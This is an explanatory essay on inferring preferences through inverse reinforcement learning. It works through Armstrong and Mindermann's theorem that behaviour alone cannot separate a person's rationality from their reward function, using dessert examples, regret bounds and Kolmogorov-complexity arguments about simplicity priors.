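# Inferring preferences when rationality is unknown: the impossibility result and what structured assumptions change

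## What does it take to infer what someone wants from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what an agent wants by inferring a reward function, a numerical statement of what is worth having, from the agent's behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is harder when the agent is a person, because people pursue what they want imperfectly and nobody knows exactly how they fall short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. How much that matters depends on what one is willing to assume about human competence.

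The problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do is older than its machine learning name, inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover a cost function from the controls that minimise it (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021). Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published a set of algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had meanwhile developed much the same approach, called dynamic discrete choice. Kang proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) that the standard versions in the two fields are the same probabilistic model.

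Labour economists use these methods to study how workers choose between job offers, health economists to infer how physicians weigh risk against benefit when choosing treatments, and engineers to work out a way of driving from recordings of good drivers. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. There, a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

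Copying what people do, without inferring what they want, is enough for some purposes but fails when circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied little, so past behaviour shows almost nothing about what Danes would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe economists who estimated what Danish car owners wanted, then computed what people with those wants would do under other tax rates. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine meant to outperform people cannot simply imitate them.

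### The parts of the problem

A *state* s is the situation a person is in, and an *action* a is something the person can do there. The environment supplies the probability of each next state s′. The *reward function* R gives a value R(s,a) to each action in each situation, and the *policy* π is the full description of what the person does in every situation, with π(a|s) the probability of taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for less: a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for each step of delay, so that a stream of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on is worth R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

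Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns wants into actions the *planner*, p. It takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes skill, forgetfulness, impatience, false beliefs and error. A planner and a reward function form a *compatible* planner-reward pair if they together produce the observed policy. The perfectly rational planner, which always returns a policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, is one of very many possible planners.

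A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would leave only one candidate. It is *partially identifiable* if the data would rule out some candidates but leave several. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this by treating a source of data as a function f from reward functions to the data they would generate. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. When the observer knows the planner and sees the whole policy, f is the planner p. When the observer does not know the planner, the data have to separate pairs, (p₁, R₁) from (p₂, R₂), which is much harder. Unlimited data is unrealistic, but assuming it ensures that any remaining ambiguity is not due to too few observations.

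### Cake and fruit

Suppose a person chooses between cake and fruit every day and takes cake 80% of the time, and an observer has watched long enough to know that figure exactly. It is then hard to believe that the person is perfectly rational, because someone who always took the better option would switch between them only if they valued both exactly equally.

Most work therefore assumes *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the option's value V:

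P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·V(b))

Here β is the strength with which value drives choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. Dividing the probability of cake by the probability of fruit cancels the sum and leaves

P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp(βΔ), where Δ = V(cake) − V(fruit).

The left side is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Taking logarithms, ln 4 = 1.39 = βΔ.

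That is one equation with two unknowns. If β = 1, cake is worth 1.39 more than fruit. If β = 0.5, the gap Δ is 2.77, so the person cares twice as much but pursues the preference half as reliably. If β = −1, the person tends to choose the worse option. Δ is then −1.39, which means they prefer fruit even though they eat cake four days in five.

If we add a habit term η, a tendency to choose an option regardless of its value, the log odds become βΔ + η. Even Δ = 0 then fits, because η = 1.39 can account for all the cake-eating by itself.

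| β | η | Δ | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 | cake |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.77 | cake, by a wider margin |
| −1 | 0 | −1.39 | fruit |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0 | neither more than the other |
| 1 | 2.39 | −1 | fruit, against a strong habit |

Every row gives cake 80% of the time. Researchers usually handle the first two rows by choosing a unit. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note that the data do not separately identify the scale of the reward and the amount of noise, so they fix the noise at 1 and measure value in the resulting units. This is sensible as long as β is positive, but it doesn't help determine η or the sign of β.

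The noise in the person's choices can be explained in two ways. Machine learning usually treats choosing fruit as a slip, or as the result of a built-in taste for randomness. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust trace to Daniel McFadden's work of 1973 and Rust's of 1987, the person chooses perfectly every day, and picks fruit when a passing craving that the observer can't see makes it the better choice. Kang's proof of equivalence means that an observer can't distinguish these explanations from any record of choices. But the right way to treat the person depends on which one is true. With β = 1, a host who serves cake every day leaves the person better off than their own choices would by about 0.28 a day if the fruit was a slip, but worse off by about 0.22 a day if it was a craving.

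### What stays ambiguous for a perfectly rational person

Some of the ambiguity would remain even if we knew the person was perfectly rational. A reward function that gives the same value to everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the person does. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

A subtler change goes by the name of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analysed in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace R by

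R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that the action may lead to. The person's behaviour does not change.

The new rewards can look odd. Suppose a person on a street can walk into a bakery, eat a cake worth 2 and go home, or walk into a greengrocer's, eat fruit worth 1 and go home. Walking is worth nothing in itself, and γ = 0.9. From the street, the bakery trip is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the greengrocer's trip is worth 0.9. If h is 10 in the bakery and 0 everywhere else, the reward for walking into the bakery becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for eating the cake becomes 2 − 10 = −8. Taken literally, these rewards describe someone who loves entering bakeries and hates cake. But the bakery trip is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−8) = 1.8, so the person still goes there.

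The trick works in general because the added terms cancel along any path. The first step adds γh(s₁) − h(s₀), the second, after discounting, adds γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁), and so on, until only −h(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, which the person's choices can't change. The trick also works when the person is noisily rational. As Kang shows, shaping changes the long-run value of every action in a given state by the same amount, and under the exponential rule, choice probabilities depend only on the differences between those values.

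For a noisily rational person whose β and γ are known, shaping is also the only ambiguity left when rewards depend on states and actions. Cao and colleagues measure this ambiguity by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one for each state. In the dessert example, there are two values to find and one observed probability, so knowing β lets us find the difference in value between cake and fruit, but not the value of either one.

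Choices reveal less about Δ when the person is perfectly rational. If such a person takes cake every time, we learn only that Δ is not negative. We can work out how large Δ is if someone with a known β takes cake 80% of the time, because we know exactly what form their mistakes take. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about noisy comparisons between courses of action, and warn that it depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise.

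### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the ambiguities of the rational case by whether any experiment could remove them. *Representational unidentifiability* covers the constant reward and changes of scale and level. If two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, they regard them as two ways of writing the same incentives, like a price in dollars or in cents. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, differ only in scale and level.

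*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions really differ but the agent's behavior in the observed environment doesn't reveal the difference. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may carry a smaller reward and lie on a shortest path to x, so that the agent collects it on the way. Moving the walls distinguishes the two explanations. In one rearranged maze, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. Amin and Singh prove that an observer of a perfectly rational agent can eliminate this kind of ambiguity if the observer has complete freedom to redesign the environment.

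The bakery example works the same way. If the bakery door is locked, anyone who tries it stays on the street. Under the original rewards, the person gives up and buys fruit. Under the shaped rewards, the person collects 9 for every push at the door and never leaves. Watching the person for one afternoon would rule out the shaped rewards. This test depends on attaching rewards to actions in states. If the reward may also depend on where the action leads, the bonus disappears whenever the door stays shut, and shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh avoid this complication by attaching rewards to states alone.

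The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the whole problem "inherently ill-posed" because several reward functions can induce the same optimal policy. This ambiguity is real but often harmless. As Skalse and colleagues point out, it does no damage if every remaining candidate leads to the same decision for the intended use. For example, someone who only wants to know which shop to recommend when both doors are open can use the shaped rewards as safely as the real ones.

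### Why unknown rationality is different

All of this assumed that the planner was known. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of unidentifiability to Amin and Singh's two. It comes from not knowing how rational the person is, and they consider it worse because watching the person in more situations may not remove it.

The negative β in the table shows why. For any planner p, its negative −p does with a reward function R whatever p would do with −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). If −p is given the reward −R, the two reversals cancel, and −p(−R) = p(R). Someone who competently seeks cake will therefore act the same way in every environment as someone who wants fruit but just as systematically defeats that wish. New environments separate reward functions by changing what a *known* planner would do with them, but here the planner changes along with the reward.

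*Regret* is the value, measured by the true reward, lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Rescaling and shaping leave many possible rewards, but a host who acts on any of them still serves the right dessert. If β could be either 1 or −1, however, the host can't tell whether the person prefers cake or fruit. Serving cake every day leads to a regret of 1.39 a day if the person wants fruit, and serving fruit leads to the same regret if they want cake. Tossing a coin each day gives an average regret of 0.69 in either case.

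A negative β can plausibly describe a particular choice, as in the last row of the table, though it would be absurd as a description of a whole person. Plenty of people would rather eat fruit but reach for the cake out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's list of systematic departures from rationality includes inconsistency over time, loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs. A method that assumes errors are random will mistake a repeated error for a preference. The planner can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) presents a method for people who are still learning how to get what they want, whereas earlier work on modelling human error had assumed a fixed policy.

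More observation can help account for habit if we can assume that the habit's strength stays the same while the values of the options vary. But this assumption, like the assumption that β is positive, is a claim about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a claim a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about the reward or the person's rationality that we cannot infer from observed behaviour.

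## What does the impossibility theorem prove?

Armstrong and Mindermann isolate the problem of unknown rationality by imagining an observer who knows both the environment and the person's policy perfectly. The observer can already predict what the person will do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. The observer must still work out which planner and which reward function produced that policy.

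Reward functions in this setting give each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. Policies are deterministic, so the person always does the same thing in the same state. This restriction rules out little, because a state can include the person's whole history, and the setting can also model behaviour that looks random. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, so it doesn't have to be competent or consistent, or resemble any real person.

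### Every reward function fits

Theorem 1 has two parts. The first is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p_π be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p_π(R) = π for every R.

The second part starts from the planner. If a planner p returns π for at least one reward function, then by definition some reward function is compatible with p and π. Together, the two parts mean that behaviour rules out no reward functions, and rules out only those planners that could never produce the behaviour.

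Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it uses a very odd planner, which describes someone whose wants have no influence on what they do. But the result doesn't depend on that planner alone. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and rewards can only be −1 or 1. There are then 16 possible reward functions and 4 possible policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners assign it the observed policy. An observer who considered all planners equally likely would therefore learn nothing about the reward from seeing everything the person does.

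The general version of this point is a formula for how well a reward function explains a policy:

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R,p)·P(p)

Here P(p) is the probability that the person has planner p. The left side is undefined without P(p), which can't be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be (here, the reward function) from what is (the behaviour) without a further assumption.

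Economists had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin assume the person is perfectly rational but let well-being depend on the options available as well as the one chosen. They imagine someone who always chooses cake over a painful early death, but who would be happiest if death were the only option. No choice between cake and death can refute this, because such a choice only shows which is better when both are available. Letting the person choose between having both options and having only death doesn't help either, because this person wants to have no way of avoiding death, and the offer provides one. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend relying on common sense, which they point out is an assumption that choices don't reveal.

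### Five explanations of one person

Suppose a person alternates between rested and tired days, whatever they eat. They eat fruit on rested days and cake on tired days. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that one can build mechanically from any policy, including this one.

The simplest degenerate pair combines the indifferent planner p_π with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. Another uses the *greedy planner* p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 for doing whatever the person does in that state and 0 for doing anything else, so the greedy planner reproduces the policy exactly. The last pair reverses both the greedy planner and its reward function. The anti-greedy planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R_π gives −1 for doing what the person does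 and 0 for anything else, so the person's actual choice always has the lowest reward.

The same reversal works on every compatible pair, including sensible ones. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel. Most people would probably describe our dessert eater as someone who wants fruit but gives in to cake when tired. In that description, the reward function R_F makes fruit worth 1 and cake worth 0 on every day, and the planner p_L (for "lapse") picks the best option on rested days and the worst on tired ones.

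| Pair | Rested: fruit, cake | Tired: fruit, cake | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | wants nothing in particular |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | gets what they want every day |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | gets what they don't want every day |
| (p_L, R_F) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | wants fruit, but lapses when tired |
| (−p_L, −R_F) | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | wants cake, but only manages to have it when tired |

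All five pairs predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but they differ on what a host should serve. If the person wants fruit but lapses when tired, the host should serve fruit on tired days. If the person wants cake but is too strict to eat it when rested, the host should serve cake on rested days. If the greedy pair is right, the host should serve whatever the person would choose, and if the anti-greedy pair is right, the host should serve the opposite. If the indifferent pair is right, it doesn't matter what the host serves.

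Unlike the degenerate pairs, which look like mathematical tricks, the last row describes a kind of person who exists. Some people deny themselves things they would enjoy, and do so less when they are tired. We might tell the two kinds of person apart by asking them, or by knowing how people usually feel about cake, but not from a record of which desserts they chose. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the right row either.

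### Half of the worst possible loss

Suppose that a machine now acts on the person's behalf. Write V_R^π(s) for the total reward, measured by R, that it can expect from following policy π starting in state s, and V_R^*(s) for the most that any policy could achieve. The regret of π is the difference:

Reg(π, R)(s) = V_R^*(s) − V_R^π(s)

The second result is that, for any policy π the machine might follow,

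max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ · max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R)(s)

The left side is the most that π could lose over all the reward functions the person might have, and the right side is half the most that any policy could lose under any reward function. So even the policy with the smallest worst-case loss could still lose at least half of the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong. One example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward signal whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reward is false, or whether showers really are excellent and the reward for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann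 treat the planner, which turns the true reward into observed behaviour, as another kind of corruption. If the planner could be anything, the behaviour is no more informative about the true reward than the robot's sensor is.

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap, D, between its best and worst policies. D is then the greatest possible regret. Under −R, each policy's total reward changes sign, so the worst policy becomes the best. If any policy π has regret x under R, meaning it falls short of the best policy by x, then it is D − x above the worst, so its regret under −R is D − x. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them must be D/2 or more. Since R and −R are both compatible with everything the person does, the machine can't rule out the one under which π has more regret. Everitt and colleagues use rewards between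 0 and 1, so their opposite of R is 1 − R, but the argument is the same.

In the dessert example, the stakes are highest when one dessert is worth 1 and the other −1. A host who tosses a coin then loses 1 a day on average, half the maximum loss of 2. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later gives a similar bound on the share of attainable value that a policy loses. In the paper's example, only one of two states is rewarding, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, so it loses half the attainable value.

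The worst-case regret is at least half the maximum, and it rises with more options. Suppose there are ten desserts, one worth 1 and the rest worth −1. However the host divides up the days, at least one dessert will appear on no more than a tenth of them. If that is the one the person wants, the host loses 2 on at least nine days out of ten, an average of at least 1.8 a day, or 90% of the maximum. This is an example of the "near-maximal" regret that Armstrong and Mindermann describe in their introduction.

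Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is allowed, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. Likewise, if every planner is allowed, behaviour has effectively no connection to preferences. When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted their paper to NeurIPS 2018, one reviewer wrote that transferring the theorem to human preferences could not have taken much work, and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution. That seems a fair judgement of the mathematics. The theorem is still a useful starting point, because it shows what happens when we assume nothing about how wants relate to behaviour, so we can see how much each assumption adds.

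### Why more observation does not help

Paul Christiano had described much the same problem in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a table listing what a human would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem, which he considered wide open, is to find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants.

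Christiano pointed out that the usual way to improve a model is to make it predict better, but a model that predicts a person perfectly can only imitate them. To do better than the person, a machine has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Better prediction doesn't reveal this, because a predictor learns equally well from mistakes and deliberate choices. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," Christiano writes. He thought simple error models were good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem proves that better prediction alone can't identify the mistakes, since their observer already has the whole table and could add nothing to it by watching for longer.

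Watching the person in new environments doesn't help either, because we can treat each new environment as a set of additional states. Suppose the observer also sees what our dessert eater does on holiday, when ill, and in a town with no bakery. The observer now has a policy that covers more states, and Theorem 1 still applies to it.

An observer who knows that the person is perfectly rational is in a very different position. In Amin and Singh's setting, each new environment adds a set of linear inequalities requiring that the person's behavior be at least as good as every alternative. Each inequality eliminates some reward functions, so a few well-chosen environments are enough to remove the experimental ambiguity. But the inequalities depend on the assumption of rationality. If the planner could be anything, someone eating fruit doesn't imply that fruit was at least as good as cake, so the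 observer has no inequality to add.

New environments can rule out a particular planner. The planner p_L picks the worst option whenever the person is tired, so seeing a tired person look both ways before crossing the road is evidence against it. But the observer can replace it with a planner that makes this mistake only when choosing dessert. That planner also has a negative, which fits the new observations equally well.

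Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand against Bob and must decide whether to call or fold. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want Bob to win and believe he will because he seems confident. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that, in practice, we could find out which by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. But they point out that anyone who judges other people this way is already making many normative assumptions, including that Alice will competently pursue what she wants once she knows the cards.

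### The four premises

The results depend on four premises: that any planner is possible, that behaviour is the only evidence, that the person has a true planner and a true reward function, and that we judge a policy by its worst case.

The first premise is the hardest to believe. In a comment on a blog post where Armstrong presents the result, a reader describes making a sandwich with a kitchen knife they could have used for self-harm. The reader argues that this one choice is reason enough to discard any pair on which they wanted to harm themselves. Armstrong replies that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a great many others remain. Both are right. We can treat the sandwich as evidence only if we assume that people don't usually do the opposite of what they want, which is a normative assumption, though a very safe one. The theorem proves that we need some such assumption,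 but it doesn't establish how much we can infer from a safe one.

The second premise excludes other sources of information. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) take the results of Armstrong and Mindermann and of Everitt and colleagues to mean that any method based only on behaviour must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. They avoid these assumptions by training a model on tasks for which they know both the behaviour and the reward. The model can then infer rewards for new tasks if the new behaviour comes from the same source. Looking inside the person's head might also help. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from her cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if we know what the parts of the program refer to, and that the same problem would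 arise with a human brain.

Armstrong's blog post gives a reason to doubt the third premise. He describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until the outsider flips it back. We could say that the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. We could also say that it wants to press the second button and the switch sets it free, or that the switch changes what it wants. We know the agent's complete algorithm, and it fits all of these descriptions equally well. There may be no fact about what such an agent wants. Christiano suspects that the same could be true of people, and that progress in cognitive science might only show that the question was never well defined. Theorem 1 would still hold in that case, since it is only about which pairs fit a policy,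 but the regret bound would not, because regret is a loss measured by the true reward.

The fourth premise doesn't account for probability. A host who is 99% sure that the person wants fruit, and who serves it every day, could lose 2 a day but expects to lose only 0.02. Most people would accept that gamble. However, the host needs a basis for the 99%, and if every planner is equally likely, the person's behaviour can't provide one.

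### Three conclusions and how to test them

*Non-uniqueness* means that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. It is the weakest of the three conclusions because it holds even for a perfectly rational person and is often harmless, as when the reward functions differ only by rescaling or shaping.

*Undetermined direction* is the conclusion that a reward function and its opposite both fit the person's behavior. It requires only that the true planner and its negative both be possible, not that every planner be possible. An observer who could rule out negative planners would know the direction of the person's preferences, even if many reward functions still fit.

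*Unavoidable regret* means that every way of acting on the inference risks a large loss. The proof of the half-maximal bound relies on undetermined direction, so the bound fails if people are at least roughly competent. But smaller losses can remain. Suppose the observer has narrowed the table down to two rows, one in which the person gets what they want every day and one in which the person wants fruit but lapses when tired. Both rows imply that the person should have fruit on rested days, so they are not opposites. On tired days the first implies cake and the second fruit, so the host can't guarantee a loss below 0.5 on any of those days.

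Because the three conclusions depend on different premises, changing a premise may remove one conclusion without removing the others. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, asks how we can know whether a result depends on the essentials of a model or on the details of its simplifying assumptions. He proposes studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and he calls a result a *robust theorem* if all the models lead to something similar. He contrasts robust theorems with the claim that species which reproduce faster have smaller average populations. That claim follows from a standard equation for population growth, but adding a single term for extra predators can reverse it.

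Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, sets out the method in more detail, using models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, the two populations rise and fall forever, and a pesticide that kills both predators and prey increases the ratio of prey to predators. If we add a limit on how many prey the environment can support, the endless cycles disappear but the pesticide's effect remains. The effect also remains if we assume a limit on how much each predator can eat. Weisberg then looks for the shared feature that produces this effect and states the result as a conditional: if a system has this feature, then, other things being equal, the pesticide will increase the ratio of prey to predators.

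We can treat the impossibility theorem in the same way, by changing one premise at a time and checking which of the three conclusions still hold. But the philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober pointed out in 1993 that if all the models are false, their agreement on a result doesn't show that the result is true. Weisberg accepts that robustness analysis doesn't confirm anything by itself, and says we still have to find out whether the real system has the feature the models share. For inferring preferences, that means finding out how people really choose.

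## Does preferring simpler explanations solve the problem?

The impossibility theorem favours no planner over another, but scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. This preference, known as Occam's razor, weakens several other theorems that look just as discouraging. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result, in their view, is that it doesn't help here. They prove that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are almost as simple as the simplest one. Their conclusion also depends on the sensible explanation being much more complex, which they do not prove.

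### How simplicity helps with other problems

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known *no-free-lunch theorems* in 1997. They studied optimisation, the search for the highest value of an unknown function by trying inputs one at a time. If every possible function is equally likely, all search methods that never repeat an input do equally well on average, so a method that moves towards higher values finds the highest one no faster on average than a method that moves towards lower values.

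A similar theorem covers learning from labelled examples. If there are two labels and every way of labelling the cases is equally likely, any method will get half of the unseen cases wrong on average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, attribute this result to the assumption of equal likelihood. Under that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence about whether tomorrow's sky will be blue or green. They instead use a *prior* (probabilities assigned before seeing any data) that gives simpler labellings more weight, and prove that some method then does better than chance.

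The guaranteed improvement is small, and a learner who prefers simple rules still needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter imagine sixteen strings of four binary digits, each labelled with its first digit. A learner who sees only the eight strings that start with 0 will probably adopt the rule "always 0" and get the other eight wrong. If a coin toss decides which strings the learner sees, the learner will very probably find the right rule.

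Simplicity helps less with optimisation. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) found only a limited benefit from a simplicity prior, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite it in saying that such a prior generally avoids no-free-lunch results. The obstacle is a function that equals 0 everywhere except at one point. With a million inputs, about 20 bits are enough to specify that point, so the function is very simple. But if the point could be anywhere, any method needs about 500,000 tries on average to find it. Because a simplicity prior gives such functions a share of the probability, the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

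Simplicity fails to solve other problems besides inferring preferences. In those cases, someone who keeps searching for a point will eventually find it, and a learner can ask for better examples. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy, so there is no more behavior to observe.

### How to measure simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K_L(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in the computer language L that outputs x. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses usually has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. The complexity of a planner-reward pair is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

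The usual simplicity prior gives each object a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the probability. Suppose an observer starts with this prior and then learns the policy π. The observer can discard every pair that doesn't produce π. The remaining pairs all predict π perfectly, so their relative probabilities stay the same:

P(p₁, R₁ | π) / P(p₂, R₂ | π) = 2^(K_L(p₂, R₂) − K_L(p₁, R₁))

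In ordinary prediction, enough data will outweigh a forecaster's initial preference for the wrong theory, because that theory makes wrong predictions. Inferring preferences differs mainly in that compatible planner-reward pairs all predict the same behaviour, so observing the person never changes their relative odds.

Those odds depend on the language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the pair we consider correct and every other pair requires an enormous program. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes any object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But that number can be as large as we like, and in this problem no amount of data will outweigh it.

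Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which short programs can perform a few basic operations, including running a planner on a reward function, building the indifferent planner or the reward function R_π from a policy, and reversing the signs of a pair. Combining these operations gives four functions, F₁ to F₄, that each turn a pair (p, R) that produces π into another pair that produces π. F₁, F₂ and F₃ give the three degenerate pairs, (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), and F₄ gives the opposite pair, (−p, −R).

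A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these transformations ever adds more than c bits:

K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c, for every pair (p, R) and every i from 1 to 4.

### What the propositions prove

Proposition 7 concerns the degenerate pairs. Let (p*, R*) be the simplest pair compatible with the policy, whatever it may be. A program can generate this pair, run p* on R* to obtain π, build the indifferent planner p_π from π, and attach a reward of 0. This is F₁, so in a c-reasonable language

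K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_L(p*, R*) + c.

The same reasoning applies to F₂ and F₃, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong states the result less formally in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, writing that the simplest explanations of human behaviour include perfect rationality, perfect anti-rationality and having no preferences at all.

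Proposition 8 concerns opposites. Reversing the signs of any compatible pair adds at most c bits. Reversing them again restores the original pair, which also adds at most c bits, so the two complexities can't be far apart in either direction:

|K_L(p, R) − K_L(−p, −R)| ≤ c

Both propositions follow almost immediately from the definition of a c-reasonable language. The substantial claim is that ordinary languages have a small c, which is plausible because finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison. But Armstrong and Mindermann never calculate c. A reviewer of an earlier draft for NeurIPS (2018) warned that the constant used there could be large and asked for an upper bound. In the later version, they give no number and call a language reasonable if its c feels "intuitively low enough".

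### Penalising slow explanations

Perhaps the degenerate pairs look simple only because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Running the greedy planner on R_π requires checking the reward for every available action, and each check runs the whole policy. With ten actions, this takes about ten times as long as running the policy once.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time. One, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs, and the other, KT, adds the running time itself. A tenfold slowdown adds only 3.3 bits under Kt. If the policy takes 1,000 steps to run, the same slowdown adds 9,000 bits under KT, which would make the greedy pair extremely improbable.

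By Proposition 10, the degenerate pairs survive both penalties. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower, but it can be modified to read the reward function's program and check whether it just runs π and gives 1 to whatever action π picks. If so, the modified planner runs π once and returns that action. Otherwise, it behaves like the usual greedy planner. Its output is always the same as the greedy planner's, but it avoids the slowdown in the degenerate pair. The same modification works for the anti-greedy pair.

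Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, but the argument about the indifferent pair is convincing without the trick. The proposition doesn't cover opposite pairs, but under Kt, changing a sign each time the planner evaluates the reward multiplies the running time by at most a small factor, so it adds only a few bits of complexity.

Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is always 0, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes both, but a pair that treats the person as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends can still meet this requirement, because it puts part of the policy in the planner and part in the reward function.

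### How close is "comparable"?

Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable in complexity if they are within c bits of each other, and conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative. This doesn't follow, because a small difference in complexity can mean a large difference in probability.

Suppose the person wants either fruit or cake, and the one they want is worth 1 and the other −1. A host serves whichever dessert the simplicity prior favours. The table shows how much the host should expect to lose each day if the prior's odds are right.

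| Difference in complexity | Odds for the simpler pair | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 bits | 32 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.002 |

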